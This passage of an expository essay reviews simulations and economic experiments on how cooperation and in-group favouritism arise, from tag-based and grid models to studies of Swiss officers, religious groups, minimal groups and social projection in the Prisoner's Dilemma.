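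Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of encounters. In a typical run, tolerance starts at about 0.5 and agents help 67% of the time. Less tolerant agents soon spread, because they receive help from many others and give it to few. By generation 70, average tolerance has fallen to 0.02 and the rate of help to 43%. Some small groups of agents have similar labels by chance. Their members help each other and multiply, until one cluster contains 75–80% of the population.

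The cluster does not last. Its members face little pressure to stay intolerant, so their tolerance drifts upwards. Eventually a mutant appears whose label is close enough to receive the cluster's help but whose tolerance is too low to return it. Its descendants prosper, share its label and help only each other. The rate of help drops while they replace the old cluster, then recovers. In the run that Riolo and colleagues plotted, this happened at generations 226 and 356.

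The results depend heavily on the number of chances to help per generation and the cost of helping. With only one or two chances, agents helped less than 5% of the time, because clusters could not get established. The rate was 74% with three chances and 79% with ten. It stayed above 73% as the cost of helping rose to 0.3, but fell to 25% at 0.5 and to 2% at 0.6.

The model also makes the less visible assumption that tolerance cannot fall below zero, so two agents with identical labels always help each other. Ten generations after a cluster takes over, 97% of its members have the same label, so most of them cannot defect against each other even if defecting would benefit them. When critics reran the simulation with one change, allowing tolerance to fall just below zero so that an agent could refuse everybody, the rate of help fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

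The model's creators replied that mutations in the rerun were strongly biased towards refusing everybody. When they weakened this bias, or made refusal a separate inherited trait, cooperation could emerge again. The amount of cooperation depended on the cost of helping, the number of encounters and how often refusers appeared. Both sides accept that defectors can invade any one cluster, but they disagree about whether new clusters form quickly enough to replace the ones that collapse. The critics are right, however, that the original result cannot show that similar labels lead to cooperation inside a group, because agents with the same label could not refuse to help each other.

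### Four strategies on a grid

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) used a model in which agents can defect against their own group. Each agent has one of four labels and two inherited rules, one for neighbours with the same label and one for neighbours with a different label. The two rules allow four strategies. The last column gives each strategy's average share over the final 100 of 2,000 cycles.

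| Strategy | Towards own label | Towards other labels | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Cooperate | Defect | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | 15% |
| Selfish | Defect | Defect | 8% |
| Traitorous | Defect | Cooperate | 2% |

The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges join. In each cycle a new agent with random traits arrives in an empty cell. Each agent then plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its neighbours (at most four). An agent's chance of reproducing starts at 12%, rises by three percentage points for each neighbour who cooperates with it and falls by one point for each neighbour it cooperates with. The offspring is a copy of its parent, apart from rare mutations, and is placed in an empty cell next to it if there is one. Finally, every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

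Because offspring stay next to their parents, an agent's neighbours tend to be relatives with the same label and the same rules. The benefit of cooperation is three times its cost, so assortment has to exceed only 1/3 for selection to favour cooperation. An ethnocentric agent with three relatives around it and one free cell has an 18% chance of reproducing, whereas a selfish agent with three selfish relatives and one free cell has a 12% chance. Clusters whose members cooperate therefore fill empty space faster.

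This explains why agents cooperate with their own group but not why they defect against other groups, since humanitarians cooperate with their relatives just as much. One explanation is that ethnocentrics hold back free riders better, meaning agents who accept cooperation and give none. Another is that ethnocentrics exploit humanitarians directly. Where clusters with different labels meet, an ethnocentric gains three points from its humanitarian neighbour, who loses one.

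Later simulations favour direct exploitation. Researchers followed 50 of these worlds cycle by cycle. Humanitarians competed well at first, with a clear lead in 16 worlds. Ethnocentrics had a clear lead in another 16, and the other 18 were close. Ethnocentrics pulled ahead in all 50 at around cycle 300, when the grid filled up and clusters ran into each other. Even then, just under a fifth of all interactions were between agents with different labels.

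The same researchers also ran the model with some strategies removed. Without ethnocentrics, an average world ended with 1,368 humanitarians, 115 selfish agents and 150 traitors, so humanitarians could keep free riders rare on their own. In worlds with only humanitarians and ethnocentrics, ethnocentrics outnumbered humanitarians by 1,369 to 257. In a statistical test on the original worlds, changes in the number of selfish agents explained essentially none of the humanitarians' decline.

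In this model, the two halves of the tribal pattern have different causes. Agents cooperate with their own group because of assortment among relatives, and they defect against outsiders, even unthreatening ones, because defecting yields a higher payoff when the outsiders cooperate regardless.

### Impostors

Impostors, who carry a tribe's label but defect against everyone, earn more than loyal members and therefore leave more offspring. Suppose members of a tribe play only each other, in random pairs, and 1% of them are impostors. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and offspring in proportion to payoffs, impostors make up about half of the tribe after ten generations. The label still identifies members perfectly but no longer predicts what they will do. Biologists discuss this as the "green beard" problem, after a hypothetical gene that gives its bearers a visible mark and makes them help others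 who have it. Cooperation breaks down if offspring can inherit the mark without the helpfulness.

In the grid model, impostors are selfish agents who share a label with cooperative neighbours. An impostor with three such neighbours has a 21% chance of reproducing, compared with 18% for an honest member in its place. But its offspring settle beside it and defect against it. When two of its three neighbours are its own offspring, its chance falls to 15%. Selfish agents limit their own growth this way and never exceed a small share of the population. Because any agent can have any label, the cooperative clusters depend on local reproduction for protection.

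A signal can also let a rare cooperative strategy spread. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, describe the "secret handshake" that the economist Arthur Robson proposed in 1990. Suppose a population is stuck with a poor outcome, and a few mutants can send a message that the others do not notice or cannot benefit from. The mutants treat the others as the others treat them, but coordinate on a better outcome with each other. In a population of defectors, they would earn 1 against ordinary players and 2 against each other, so they would do better than the rest and spread.

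Robson's argument works best in games where the better outcome is itself an equilibrium, so that mutants who recognize each other have no reason to depart from it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a second mutant can copy the handshake and then defect, earning 3 from each of the original mutants. The handshake also requires a message that the existing population doesn't already send, because otherwise newcomers can't distinguish each other from everyone else.

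Heller and Mohlin work out when cooperation can survive deception. In their model, players can pay for greater cognitive sophistication, which gives them some chance of deceiving less sophisticated partners about what they intend to do. When nobody deceives anybody, players see each other's preferences. The effective cost of deception is the cost of the extra sophistication divided by the probability that the deception works, at whichever level of sophistication makes this ratio smallest. An efficient outcome, such as mutual cooperation, is stable if and only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than this effective cost. (The result also requires that players have some way to punish a partner, which defecting provides here.)

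With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1. If the ability to deceive lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 and works half the time, the player loses an average of 1.2 per successful deception. This exceeds the gain, so cooperation is stable. If the ability lowers the payoff by only 0.4, the average loss is 0.8 and cooperation is not stable. A label that is hard to fake can therefore support cooperation even if some people fake it. An accent takes years to acquire and a badge takes minutes, so an accent should protect a tribe much better.

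### Recognition codes that arise and decay

Behaviour can also serve as a group label. In the Nautilus article *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?*, Simon DeDeo describes a simulation in which he and John Miller evolved simple decision-making machines with a little memory. The machines played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with each partner, and successful ones passed their strategies to the next generation with occasional errors. DeDeo and Miller expected tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

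In DeDeo and Miller's simulations, a single type of machine would take over the population for hundreds of generations and then suddenly collapse. DeDeo and Miller found that the dominant machines were using their opening moves as a code. For example, a machine might cooperate, defect twice, cooperate, defect and cooperate again. If its partner made exactly the same moves, both switched to permanent cooperation. If the partner deviated, the machine defected against it forever, even when this lowered its own payoff. A six-move code has 64 possible versions, so a machine playing at random would match it only once in 64 tries on average. Tit-for-tat machines did not play the code, and they died out along with all the others that didn't.

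In the run that DeDeo shows, the first such regime lasted from about generation 300 to about generation 450. It ended because copying errors built up in the code until the dominant machines no longer recognized each other. They then treated their relatives as outsiders, and the population fell into mutual defection until another code emerged.

The code works better than an arbitrary label because a machine with the right opening moves is probably a copy, which will also cooperate afterwards. But the opening moves and the later cooperation are separate parts of the machine, so a mutation could in principle preserve one and change the other. These machines also play many rounds with each partner, so the simulation is weaker evidence about one-shot games than the grid model is. It shows most clearly that strict recognition excludes not only strangers but also relatives that have changed a little.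 Team-mates in computer tournaments have used similar codes, but their designers added the codes deliberately.

### Favouritism when labels mean nothing

In all of these models the label carries some information, because agents with the same label tend to share ancestors or rules. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, removed that connection by randomly assigning labels to 1,000 individuals who all learn and decide in the same way and don't inherit strategies. The labels matter only because each person judges members of their own group individually but lumps outsiders together, a tendency psychologists call outgroup homogeneity bias.

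Each individual plays repeatedly with ten fixed neighbours and estimates how likely each neighbour is to cooperate if the individual cooperates and if the individual defects. Both estimates start at one half. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, individuals follow the evidential rule for dependence and cooperate if the first estimate exceeds the second by more than 1/3. Over many rounds, the individual and the neighbour adjust to each other's behaviour, and the two estimates move apart.

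When individuals judged everyone separately, cooperation rose to about 84%, and labels made no difference. At first nearly everyone defects, because both estimates are equal. Each time a neighbour also defects, the estimate for defecting falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, reaching 1/7 after five mutual defections. The gap between the estimates is then about 0.36, and the individual tries cooperating. If the neighbour does the same, both estimates come to favour cooperation and the pair settles into it.

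With the bias, an individual pools the results from all outsiders. Someone with five neighbours in the other group can learn from five mutual defections in a single round, so cooperation with outsiders rises faster at first, but it is also easier to lose. If the first outsider to receive cooperation responds by defecting, the individual's estimate for cooperating falls to 1/3, the gap shrinks to about 0.19, and the individual goes back to defecting against all five, including the four who had no part in the incident. Those four then lower their own estimates for the individual's entire group, and defection spreads between the groups. Inside a group, the same incident would affect only two people.

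The result was strong favouritism towards people who were no more cooperative by nature than anyone else. This is a serious alternative to the explanation that members cooperate because they are alike. Both groups contain the same kinds of people, but a researcher who saw only the final pattern might conclude that members were more similar to each other than to outsiders. Individuals would have accurate evidence that their own group cooperated with them more, but their habit of treating outsiders as all the same had helped to cause the difference.

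The model also makes the testable prediction that favouritism weakens as the benefit of cooperation grows and as the number of groups grows. With more groups, fewer of a person's neighbours share a label, so a dispute with one of them affects fewer others. Having fewer neighbours also helped in a simulated population with 20 groups, but made little difference in one with two groups, where cooperation with outsiders failed even when each person had only three neighbours. Montrey and Shultz point to experiments in which taking an outsider's perspective reduced stereotyping and favouritism. Those findings fit the model, though they would also fit an explanation based on care.

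The process depends on repeated play with the same partners. If each pair met only once, nobody could learn how a partner responds, and individuals who started with equal estimates would have no reason to cooperate with anyone. Montrey and Shultz attribute favouritism to direct reciprocity and a perceptual bias, so their model has no bearing on whether group members should cooperate in a true one-shot game.

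### Local reproduction and the cost of telling groups apart

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce favouritism, but not that people or animals came to favour their own group in that way. Researchers can partly make up for this by changing the assumptions one at a time. Hammond and Axelrod still got their result when they halved and doubled the size of the grid, the number of labels, the cost of cooperating and other settings. But in all of these tests they kept the rule that offspring live next to their parents.

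*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* varies that rule and finds that small changes in where offspring settle significantly affect how likely ethnocentric behaviour is. Playing with neighbours produces it only if those neighbours are very likely to be close relatives. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, similarly conclude that keeping offspring nearby creates cooperation and that labels maintain it. Mathematical models of populations without geography need more special conditions, such as many possible labels and different mutation rates for labels and strategies.

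Ethnocentric agents also lose their advantage if telling groups apart lowers their chance of reproducing enough. Humanitarian and selfish agents can ignore labels, but ethnocentric and traitorous agents have to read them and react. Kaznatcheev (2010), in *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism*, modeled this as a penalty on the basic chance of reproducing for agents who discriminate. That chance was 10%, and each act of cooperation lowered the giver's chance by one percentage point and raised the recipient's by 2.5 points. A penalty of only 0.4 to 0.45 points was enough for humanitarians to overtake ethnocentrics. With a penalty of 0.7 points or more, about 1,000 humanitarians lived on the grid, compared with about 200 when the penalty was close to zero.

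However, agents cooperated slightly less when humanitarians dominated, in about 91.5% of decisions compared with about 95.5% when ethnocentrics dominated. In two worlds that Kaznatcheev compared, selfish agents did around five times better in the humanitarian one, and this reduced cooperation by more than humanitarians increased it by cooperating across groups. So ethnocentrics suppress free riders, although this is not how they defeat humanitarians.

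*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. This finding and Kaznatcheev's come from different comparisons. Kaznatcheev kept the labels but penalized agents for using them, so some agents still discriminated and exploited the humanitarians. Without labels, no agent can discriminate, and cooperators who live among their relatives do well enough. Labels may therefore help sustain cooperation in a world that already has groups, but this does not mean that creating groups would increase it.

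*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* explains that evolutionary models show which behaviour succeeds under given conditions, and that any psychological trait that produces the behaviour would succeed equally well. The models therefore can't show whether people favour their own group out of affection, obedience to a norm or evidential reasoning. To find out, researchers need to put people in situations where these motives lead to different choices.

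## Experiments on how people treat their own group

In a typical experiment on group favouritism, each person plays one round of a game for real money, knowing little about their anonymous partner except whether they belong to the same group. Researchers compare how people treat members and outsiders, then change one feature of the game at a time to find out why the treatment differs.

### The average difference

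Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled the results of many such experiments. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group than with outsiders, a small to medium effect. If both sets of choices followed bell curves of equal width, a random choice toward a member would be more generous than one toward an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference.

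The effect averaged 0.42 in social dilemmas, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's payoff depends on what the others do, but only 0.19 in games without this interdependence, such as the dictator game. Dependence between choices cannot explain the favouritism in those games. Balliet and colleagues also found more favouritism when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, and when players chose at the same time rather than in turn.

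Nationality has a similar effect. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) found parochialism, the tendency to cooperate more with one's own group than with outsiders, across the 42 countries studied.

### Swiss platoons

Members of real groups often resemble each other before they join, so it is hard to isolate the effect of membership. In *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006) avoided this problem by studying new officers whom the Swiss Army had randomly assigned to platoons for a four-week course. The platoons did not compete with each other, but after three weeks the officers were spending more of their free time with their own platoon.

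In the third week, 116 officers played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each had 20 points and could either keep them all or pass them all to a partner, who would receive double. The payoffs, divided by 20, are the familiar 3, 2, 1 and 0. Officers knew their partner's platoon but not the partner's name. They learned the results by post after the platoons had broken up, so nobody could reward or punish a partner during the course.

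| Partner | Officers who cooperated | Cooperation they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Own platoon | 69% | 57% |
| Another platoon | 50% | 41% |

A gap of 19 percentage points is about 0.44 standard deviations, close to the average for social dilemmas. But half of the officers paired with outsiders still cooperated. Each officer faced only one kind of partner, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have cooperated with their own platoon and defected against another. If the two sets of officers were alike, the rates imply that the share was between 19% and 50%.

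Officers also expected more cooperation from their own platoon. Once Goette and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the partner's platoon made little difference to whether an officer cooperated. This suggests that officers cooperated with their platoon because they expected cooperation in return. However, they stated their expectations after choosing, and people may assume that others will do as they did, a tendency called social projection.

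Trust alone gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, so officers who responded to it must have wanted to return an expected kindness, seen their own choices as linked to their partners', or had some motive beyond their own points.

### Christians and atheists

Religious groups have a much longer history than platoons, but the best recent experiment on them found a smaller effect. Isler, Yilmaz and Maule (2021), in *Religion, Parochialism and Intuitive Cooperation*, recruited 1,280 practising Christians in the United States and 1,280 atheists. Each person had 50 cents and could give any part of it to a partner, who would receive double.

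Of the Christians, 864 saw a short profile that identified their partner as a Christian or an atheist. The profile also listed the partner's country, age group, language and recruitment platform, all of which matched the participant's own. The other 416 saw no profile. The averages below combine the study's separate results for quick and slow decisions.

| Christian's partner | Average gift | Gift expected from partner |
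|---|---|---|
| Christian | 32.4 cents | 30.0 cents |
| Atheist | 29.8 cents | 26.6 cents |
| No profile | 31.8 cents | Not reported |

Christians gave fellow believers only 2.6 cents more than they gave atheists, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and in an analysis that included people who saw no profile, the effect of the partner's identity was not significant. Isler and colleagues suggest that the other details in the profile weakened the effect by reminding people of what they shared with the partner, especially their country.

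Confusion about the game doesn't seem to explain the favouritism. Among the 713 Christians who correctly identified both the most selfish choice and the best choice for the pair, the gap was larger, at about 4.1 cents. The favouritism also didn't look like a reflex. The gap was 1.1 cents among people who had to decide within 10 seconds and 3.9 cents among those who had to wait at least 20 seconds, although the difference between these gaps was not significant.

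Atheists behaved much like Christians. Across both groups, people gave an average of 33.1 cents to their own side and 29.5 cents to the other.

As in the platoons, people's expectations closely matched their behaviour. The correlation between what Christians gave and what they expected to receive was 0.75 with Christian partners and 0.68 with atheists. Isler and colleagues attribute the favouritism mainly to strong reciprocity, a willingness to make a sacrifice to cooperate with people one expects to cooperate too. Someone with this motive would treat atheists and Christians alike if they expected the same from both.

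### Groups with nothing in common

Platoons and churches give members friends, habits and shared experiences as well as a label. To study the effect of the label alone, psychologists assign people arbitrarily to what they call minimal groups. Henri Tajfel developed this method around 1970. His participants divided points between two other people, knowing only each person's code number and group. They could not give points to themselves, so they appeared to have nothing to gain from favouring their own group, but many still favoured it.

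Tajfel's explanation became part of social identity theory. As Everett and colleagues describe it, people come to see themselves partly as interchangeable members of a group, and the group's success improves their opinion of themselves. They may therefore want their group to do well, or to do better than another group, even if they get nothing from it.

Jacob Rabbie and others objected that participants did have something to gain. Each person received points from other participants, so someone who expected group members to favour each other might do the same, hoping to be favoured too. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this by promising some participants a fixed payment. These participants did not favour their own group, while those whose earnings depended on others' decisions did.

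Yamagishi developed this idea into the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity. It is "generalized" because someone who helps one member can expect help from another, and "bounded" because people expect this only within the group. *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization* (De Dreu, Gross and Romano, 2023) adopts Yamagishi's description of groups as containers of this kind of reciprocity. A good reputation gives a person access to the exchange, so helping members is worthwhile even if they will never repay the favour themselves.

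No such exchange exists in an anonymous one-shot game, so the theory has to assume that a shared label triggers a habit of treating members as if the exchange existed. Capraro and Halpern's explanation also relies on people carrying over beliefs from daily life.

### What the partner knows

Yamagishi tested the theory by changing what the partner knew. In the common-knowledge condition, both people know that they belong to the same group. In the unilateral condition, only the player knows this, and the player is aware that the partner doesn't. Such a partner has no reason to treat the player as a fellow member or to think less of the player for being disloyal, so the main explanations make different predictions.

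| Explanation | Both know | Only the player knows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reciprocity or reputation | Favouritism | Little or none |
| Care for members | Favouritism | Favouritism |
| Dependence between choices | Favouritism, if the partner also chooses | Weaker favouritism |

Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, had 92 non-students play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with partners from minimal groups. Participants favoured their own group only when group membership was common knowledge. Those who were more afraid of disapproval showed more favouritism, which fits the idea that concern for reputation drives it.

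This result is strong evidence against simple care, but it does not rule out dependence. A player might reason that a fellow member in the same position will make the same choice. But a partner who doesn't know the player's group is in a different position, so the player's choice is weaker evidence of what that partner will do. Hiding the player's group could therefore reduce cooperation even if nobody cared about reputation.

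The dictator game can rule out dependence because the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to predict. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, used it to compare reciprocity with Brent Simpson's theory that belonging to the same group makes people less greedy but no less afraid that a partner will exploit them. Recipients cannot exploit anyone, so Simpson's theory predicts favouritism whether or not recipients know the dictator's group. Yamagishi and Mifune found that dictators favoured their own group only when recipients knew the dictator's group. Expected reciprocity or a concern for reputation explains this result better than dependence does.

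The evidence is weaker for groups that people belong to in daily life. Everett and colleagues describe a dictator game that Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner ran with real university groups. Students gave more to members of their own group, particularly when the recipient knew the giver was a member. Everett and colleagues conclude that both expectations and preferences were involved. People may care about classmates in a way they do not care about strangers who share only a label.

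### Caring about members

In 2009, Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li reported evidence that even an arbitrary group label can change how much people value each other's payoffs. According to Everett and colleagues, Chen and Li's participants gave 47% more to members of their own group than to outsiders in charitable redistributions. They were also 19% more likely to reward a member of their own group for good behaviour, and they punished members less for bad behaviour.

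People can also cooperate both because they care about each other and because they expect cooperation in return, and those who care more may rightly expect more cooperation. A correlation between cooperation and expectations therefore does not show that care is absent.

Everett and colleagues also cite a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which Daniel Batson and Nadia Ahmad encouraged participants to feel empathy for their partner. The participants cooperated more even though they knew their partner had already defected. Neither dependence nor the hope of a return from that partner can explain this. But Batson and Ahmad created the empathy directly, so their experiment doesn't show how much empathy a shared group label would produce.

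Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012), in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, tested how much friendship adds to the effect of a group label by comparing the platoons with minimal groups of officers whose social security numbers ended in the same digit. Cooperation was 20 points higher within platoons than between them, but only 10 points higher within minimal groups than between them. The 10-point gap was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two gaps. Cooperation with outsiders was the same for platoons and minimal groups, so all of the extra favouritism in platoons came from greater cooperation with members.

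Punishment showed a clearer difference. After the first game, Goette and colleagues gave other officers 70 points each and let them spend up to 10 punishing a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each point spent took three from that player. In the minimal groups, officers spent about 1.5 points less punishing defectors from their own group than defectors from outside it. In the platoons, officers punished defectors from both groups equally but spent about 1.4 points more when the victim came from their own platoon.

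Officers behaved as though their platoon-mates were entitled to cooperation from everyone. They were not especially lenient toward defectors from their own platoon, as they should have been if friendship only made people value members more. This behavior could reflect a norm that protects members. Goette and colleagues suggest that officers felt more empathy for a victim they knew, and that this empathy did not extend to the defector.

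It is also unclear whether identifying with a group makes people cooperate. De Dreu and colleagues argue that identification is probably a result of cooperation, because a group has to exist before anyone can identify with it. Hajikhameneh, Kimbrough and Stoddard (2023), in *Do Individualists and Collectivists Cooperate Differently?*, tried to strengthen group identity among players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by letting group members chat while they put pictures in order. The chat mostly had no effect on the players' strategies, but they defected more when the payoff for defecting was higher.

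### Helping members without harming outsiders

Someone who cooperates with their own group and defects against outsiders may want to help the group, hurt the outsiders, or both. An ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma can't separate these motives, because defecting against outsiders is also the selfish choice. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) designed games that can separate them.

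In their first two experiments, participants belonged to one of two groups of four, and each had ten units to keep or contribute. Some could contribute to a pool that helped only their own group. Others could contribute to a pool that helped their own group just as much but also took money from the other group. Everyone could instead contribute to a pool that helped both groups.

| Use of one unit | Giver receives | Each fellow member receives | Each outsider receives | Total |
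|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | €1.00 | €0 | €0 | €1.00 |
| Help own group | €0.50 | €0.50 | €0 | €2.00 |
| Help own group and harm outsiders | €0.50 | €0.50 | −€0.25 | €1.00 |
| Help everyone | €0.25 | €0.25 | €0.25 | €2.00 |

Social identity theory, as Aaldering and colleagues interpret it, predicts that people will give more when their gift also harms outsiders, because the harm puts their group further ahead. They derive the same prediction from the theory that cooperation within groups evolved through violent competition between groups. Bounded generalized reciprocity predicts little difference, because the gift benefits group members equally whether or not it harms outsiders.

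People gave less to their group when doing so would harm outsiders. In the first experiment, with 101 participants, the average contribution to the group's own pool was 3.7 units in the harmless version and 2.8 in the harmful one. In the second, with 174 participants, the averages were 3.6 and 2.7. The drop came from people who had made generous choices in an earlier test of how they divided points with a stranger. The others gave about the same amount in both versions.

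Aaldering and colleagues conclude that reciprocity best explains their results. Reciprocity alone does not predict the drop, so they combine it with evidence that generous people are reluctant to harm anyone.

In the third experiment, 169 participants could divide €10 among all the options. On average, they kept €4.04, gave €2.94 to their own group's harmless pool and €2.11 to the pool for everyone, and put €0.91 into the harmful pool. The harmful pool gave their own group no more than the harmless one did. Even so, 8% of participants put more into it than into the harmless pool, while 71% did the opposite. Hostility may therefore motivate a few people, but it isn't needed to explain why most favour their own group.

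The preference for helping one's own group over helping everyone is harder to interpret. In the first two experiments, each euro contributed to the group's pool cost the giver €0.50, while each euro contributed to everyone's pool cost €0.75, so some people may have chosen the cheaper way to be generous. For some participants in the third experiment, Aaldering and colleagues reduced the cost of helping everyone to €0.60. These participants gave just as much to their own group's harmless pool, so the price is probably not the whole explanation.

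Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, also found that generous people were not especially loyal to their own side. They randomly assigned 4,846 online workers to a yellow or purple team and later asked them to share 40 cents with a stranger. People who gave more felt closer to both teams, but the link was about twice as strong for the opposing team. These people were also more willing to vote for the other team's colour when this could prevent a deadlock in which nobody got a bonus. All these associations were weak.

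Balliet and colleagues likewise attribute the average difference to favouring members rather than punishing outsiders. The Christians' gifts fit this explanation less well, since partners without a profile received almost as much as fellow believers and more than atheists. But these differences were small, and without a profile the Christians also did not know their partner's country, age group or language.

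Competition between groups can make people hostile to outsiders. Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010), in *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, ran experiments with 525 Swiss officers. When platoons did not compete, officers cooperated more with their own platoon and punished people who defected. Competition between platoons further increased cooperation within them, but officers then also punished outsiders who had cooperated.

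### From cooperation rates to dependence

Suppose that half of the pairs in the first platoon experiment came from the same platoon and half from different ones, and that all officers chose independently at the observed rates of 69% and 50%. Across all pairs, a cooperator's partner would cooperate 61% of the time and a defector's partner 57% of the time. This difference of about 4 percentage points is far below the 50 that would make cooperating worthwhile at these stakes. It would disappear for an officer who knew whether their partner came from the same platoon, because the officer's own choice would then give no further information about the partner's.

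The weaker favouritism when players take turns does not settle the matter either. Dependence could explain it, since a player who has seen the partner's move no longer needs to use their own choice to predict it. But a player who only wanted to return kindness would also pay less attention to the partner's group, because they would no longer need it to predict the move.

To find out whether an officer had a selfish reason to cooperate, an experimenter would need to ask the officer to predict what the partner would do if the officer cooperated and what the partner would do if the officer defected. An officer might expect 57% cooperation in both cases, or 80% if they cooperated and 25% if they defected. At these stakes, only the second pair would give the officer a selfish reason to cooperate, and only if the officer accepts evidential reasoning. Goette and colleagues asked for expectations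 after the officers had chosen, so each officer could report only what they believed after making that choice.

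## Experiments on whether people take their own choice as evidence

Group identity could give a selfish player a reason to cooperate if people take their own choice as evidence of what others will choose, and do so more with members of their own group. Psychologists study this as part of social projection, people's tendency to expect others to be like themselves.

### Projection onto members and outsiders

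In *Evidential Equilibria in Static Games*, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2012) cite a 1977 experiment in which Lee Ross and others asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "REPENT". Students who agreed expected 63.5% of their peers to agree, while those who refused expected 23.3% to. People seem to need little effort to project their own choices onto others, since they do it just as much when they are busy with another task. In games, they also seem to project their choices onto human partners but not onto nonhuman ones.

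Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, pooled earlier studies and found that people project more onto their own group than onto out-groups. Across 48 studies, the average correlation between people's descriptions of themselves and of their in-group was 0.46, compared with 0.13 for out-groups. Riketta and Sacramento (2008), who report these averages in *They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me*, add that people project even onto artificial groups they have no experience of or stereotypes about.

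These correlations are for traits and attitudes rather than moves in a game, so they give only a rough idea of how projection could affect cooperation. When half of all players cooperate, the correlation between two players' moves equals the dependence between them. If people projected their moves as strongly as their traits, they would perceive a dependence of 0.46 with members of their own group and 0.13 with outsiders. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both values are below the threshold of 1/2, so a selfish player would defect against everyone. If the benefit of cooperation were three times its cost, the threshold would be 1/3, and the same player would cooperate with members and defect against outsiders.

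How much people project onto outsiders also depends on how the groups get along. Riketta and Sacramento told some participants that their group was cooperating with another group and told others that the two were competing. One experiment used fictitious work groups, and the other used psychology departments at two universities. In both, participants judged the out-group to be more like themselves when they thought the groups were cooperating. Seeing the two groups as one did not explain this effect. Hostility may therefore lead two tribes to underestimate how similarly they reason.

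### Voting as a sign of turnout

One vote almost never decides a national election, so a person who considers only what their vote will cause has little reason to vote. In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky proposed that people vote partly because they see their own decision as a sign of what like-minded people will do. A supporter who stays home would then expect other supporters to stay home too.

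Quattrone and Tversky asked students to imagine supporting a party in a fictional country. Some students read that turnout among the parties' own supporters would decide the election, and others read that voters without a party would decide it. Although a single vote had the same tiny effect in both versions, students were more willing to vote if they had read that supporters like them would decide the result. This fits evidential reasoning well, but students who wanted to do their share for the party might have answered the same way.

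Dhami and al-Nowaihi also point to surveys taken before American presidential elections. In 1952, Democratic voters' confidence in a Democratic win and Republican voters' confidence in a Republican win added up to 167%. If everyone had made the same estimate from the same public information, the total would have been 100%. However, wishful thinking would also push the total above 100%, and so would having friends who mostly support one's own party.

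### When players know their partner's move

If people cooperate because of evidential reasoning, they should stop once they know what their partner did, even if the partner cooperated. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested this in 1992 with one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. *Social Projection and a Quantum Approach for Behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Busemeyer and Pothos, 2012) gives the defection rates used to calculate these cooperation rates.

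| What the player knew | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The partner had defected | 3% |
| The partner had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the partner's move | 37% |

Reciprocity cannot explain this pattern, because people who want to return a kindness should cooperate most when they know their partner has cooperated. If players who did not know their partner's move had acted as they would have after learning it, between 3% and 16% of them would have cooperated. At least 21 percentage points of their cooperation rate therefore need another explanation. Several other teams have replicated the result.

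Busemeyer and Pothos argue that ordinary probability theory cannot account for these figures, because the rate for players who don't know the other player's choice should lie between the other two rates. They propose a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory and combines the attraction of the higher payoff with social projection.

But ordinary evidential reasoning would produce the same pattern. A player who sees enough dependence between the two choices will cooperate before learning the partner's move and defect afterwards, whatever the move was. This is consistent, because learning the move removes the player's only reason to cooperate.

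Shafir and Tversky had a different explanation, that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through what they would do in each possible case. A player who doesn't notice that defecting is better in both cases might cooperate without any view about how the two choices are linked. The experiment also did not involve groups, so it cannot show whether shared identity makes people more likely to reason evidentially.

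### A last-minute switch

In 2012, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone published three studies of a modified Prisoner's Dilemma that they designed to test projection against rival explanations. Participants advised an imaginary player who had already chosen a move but could switch at the last minute. In one version, switching would change only this player's move. In the other, it would also reverse the partner's move, from cooperation to defection or from defection to cooperation.

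A player who projects expects the partner to have made the same first move.

| First move | If only the player's move changes | If both moves change |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Switch (2 becomes 3) | Stay (2 becomes 1) |
| Defect | Stay (1 becomes 0) | Switch (1 becomes 2) |

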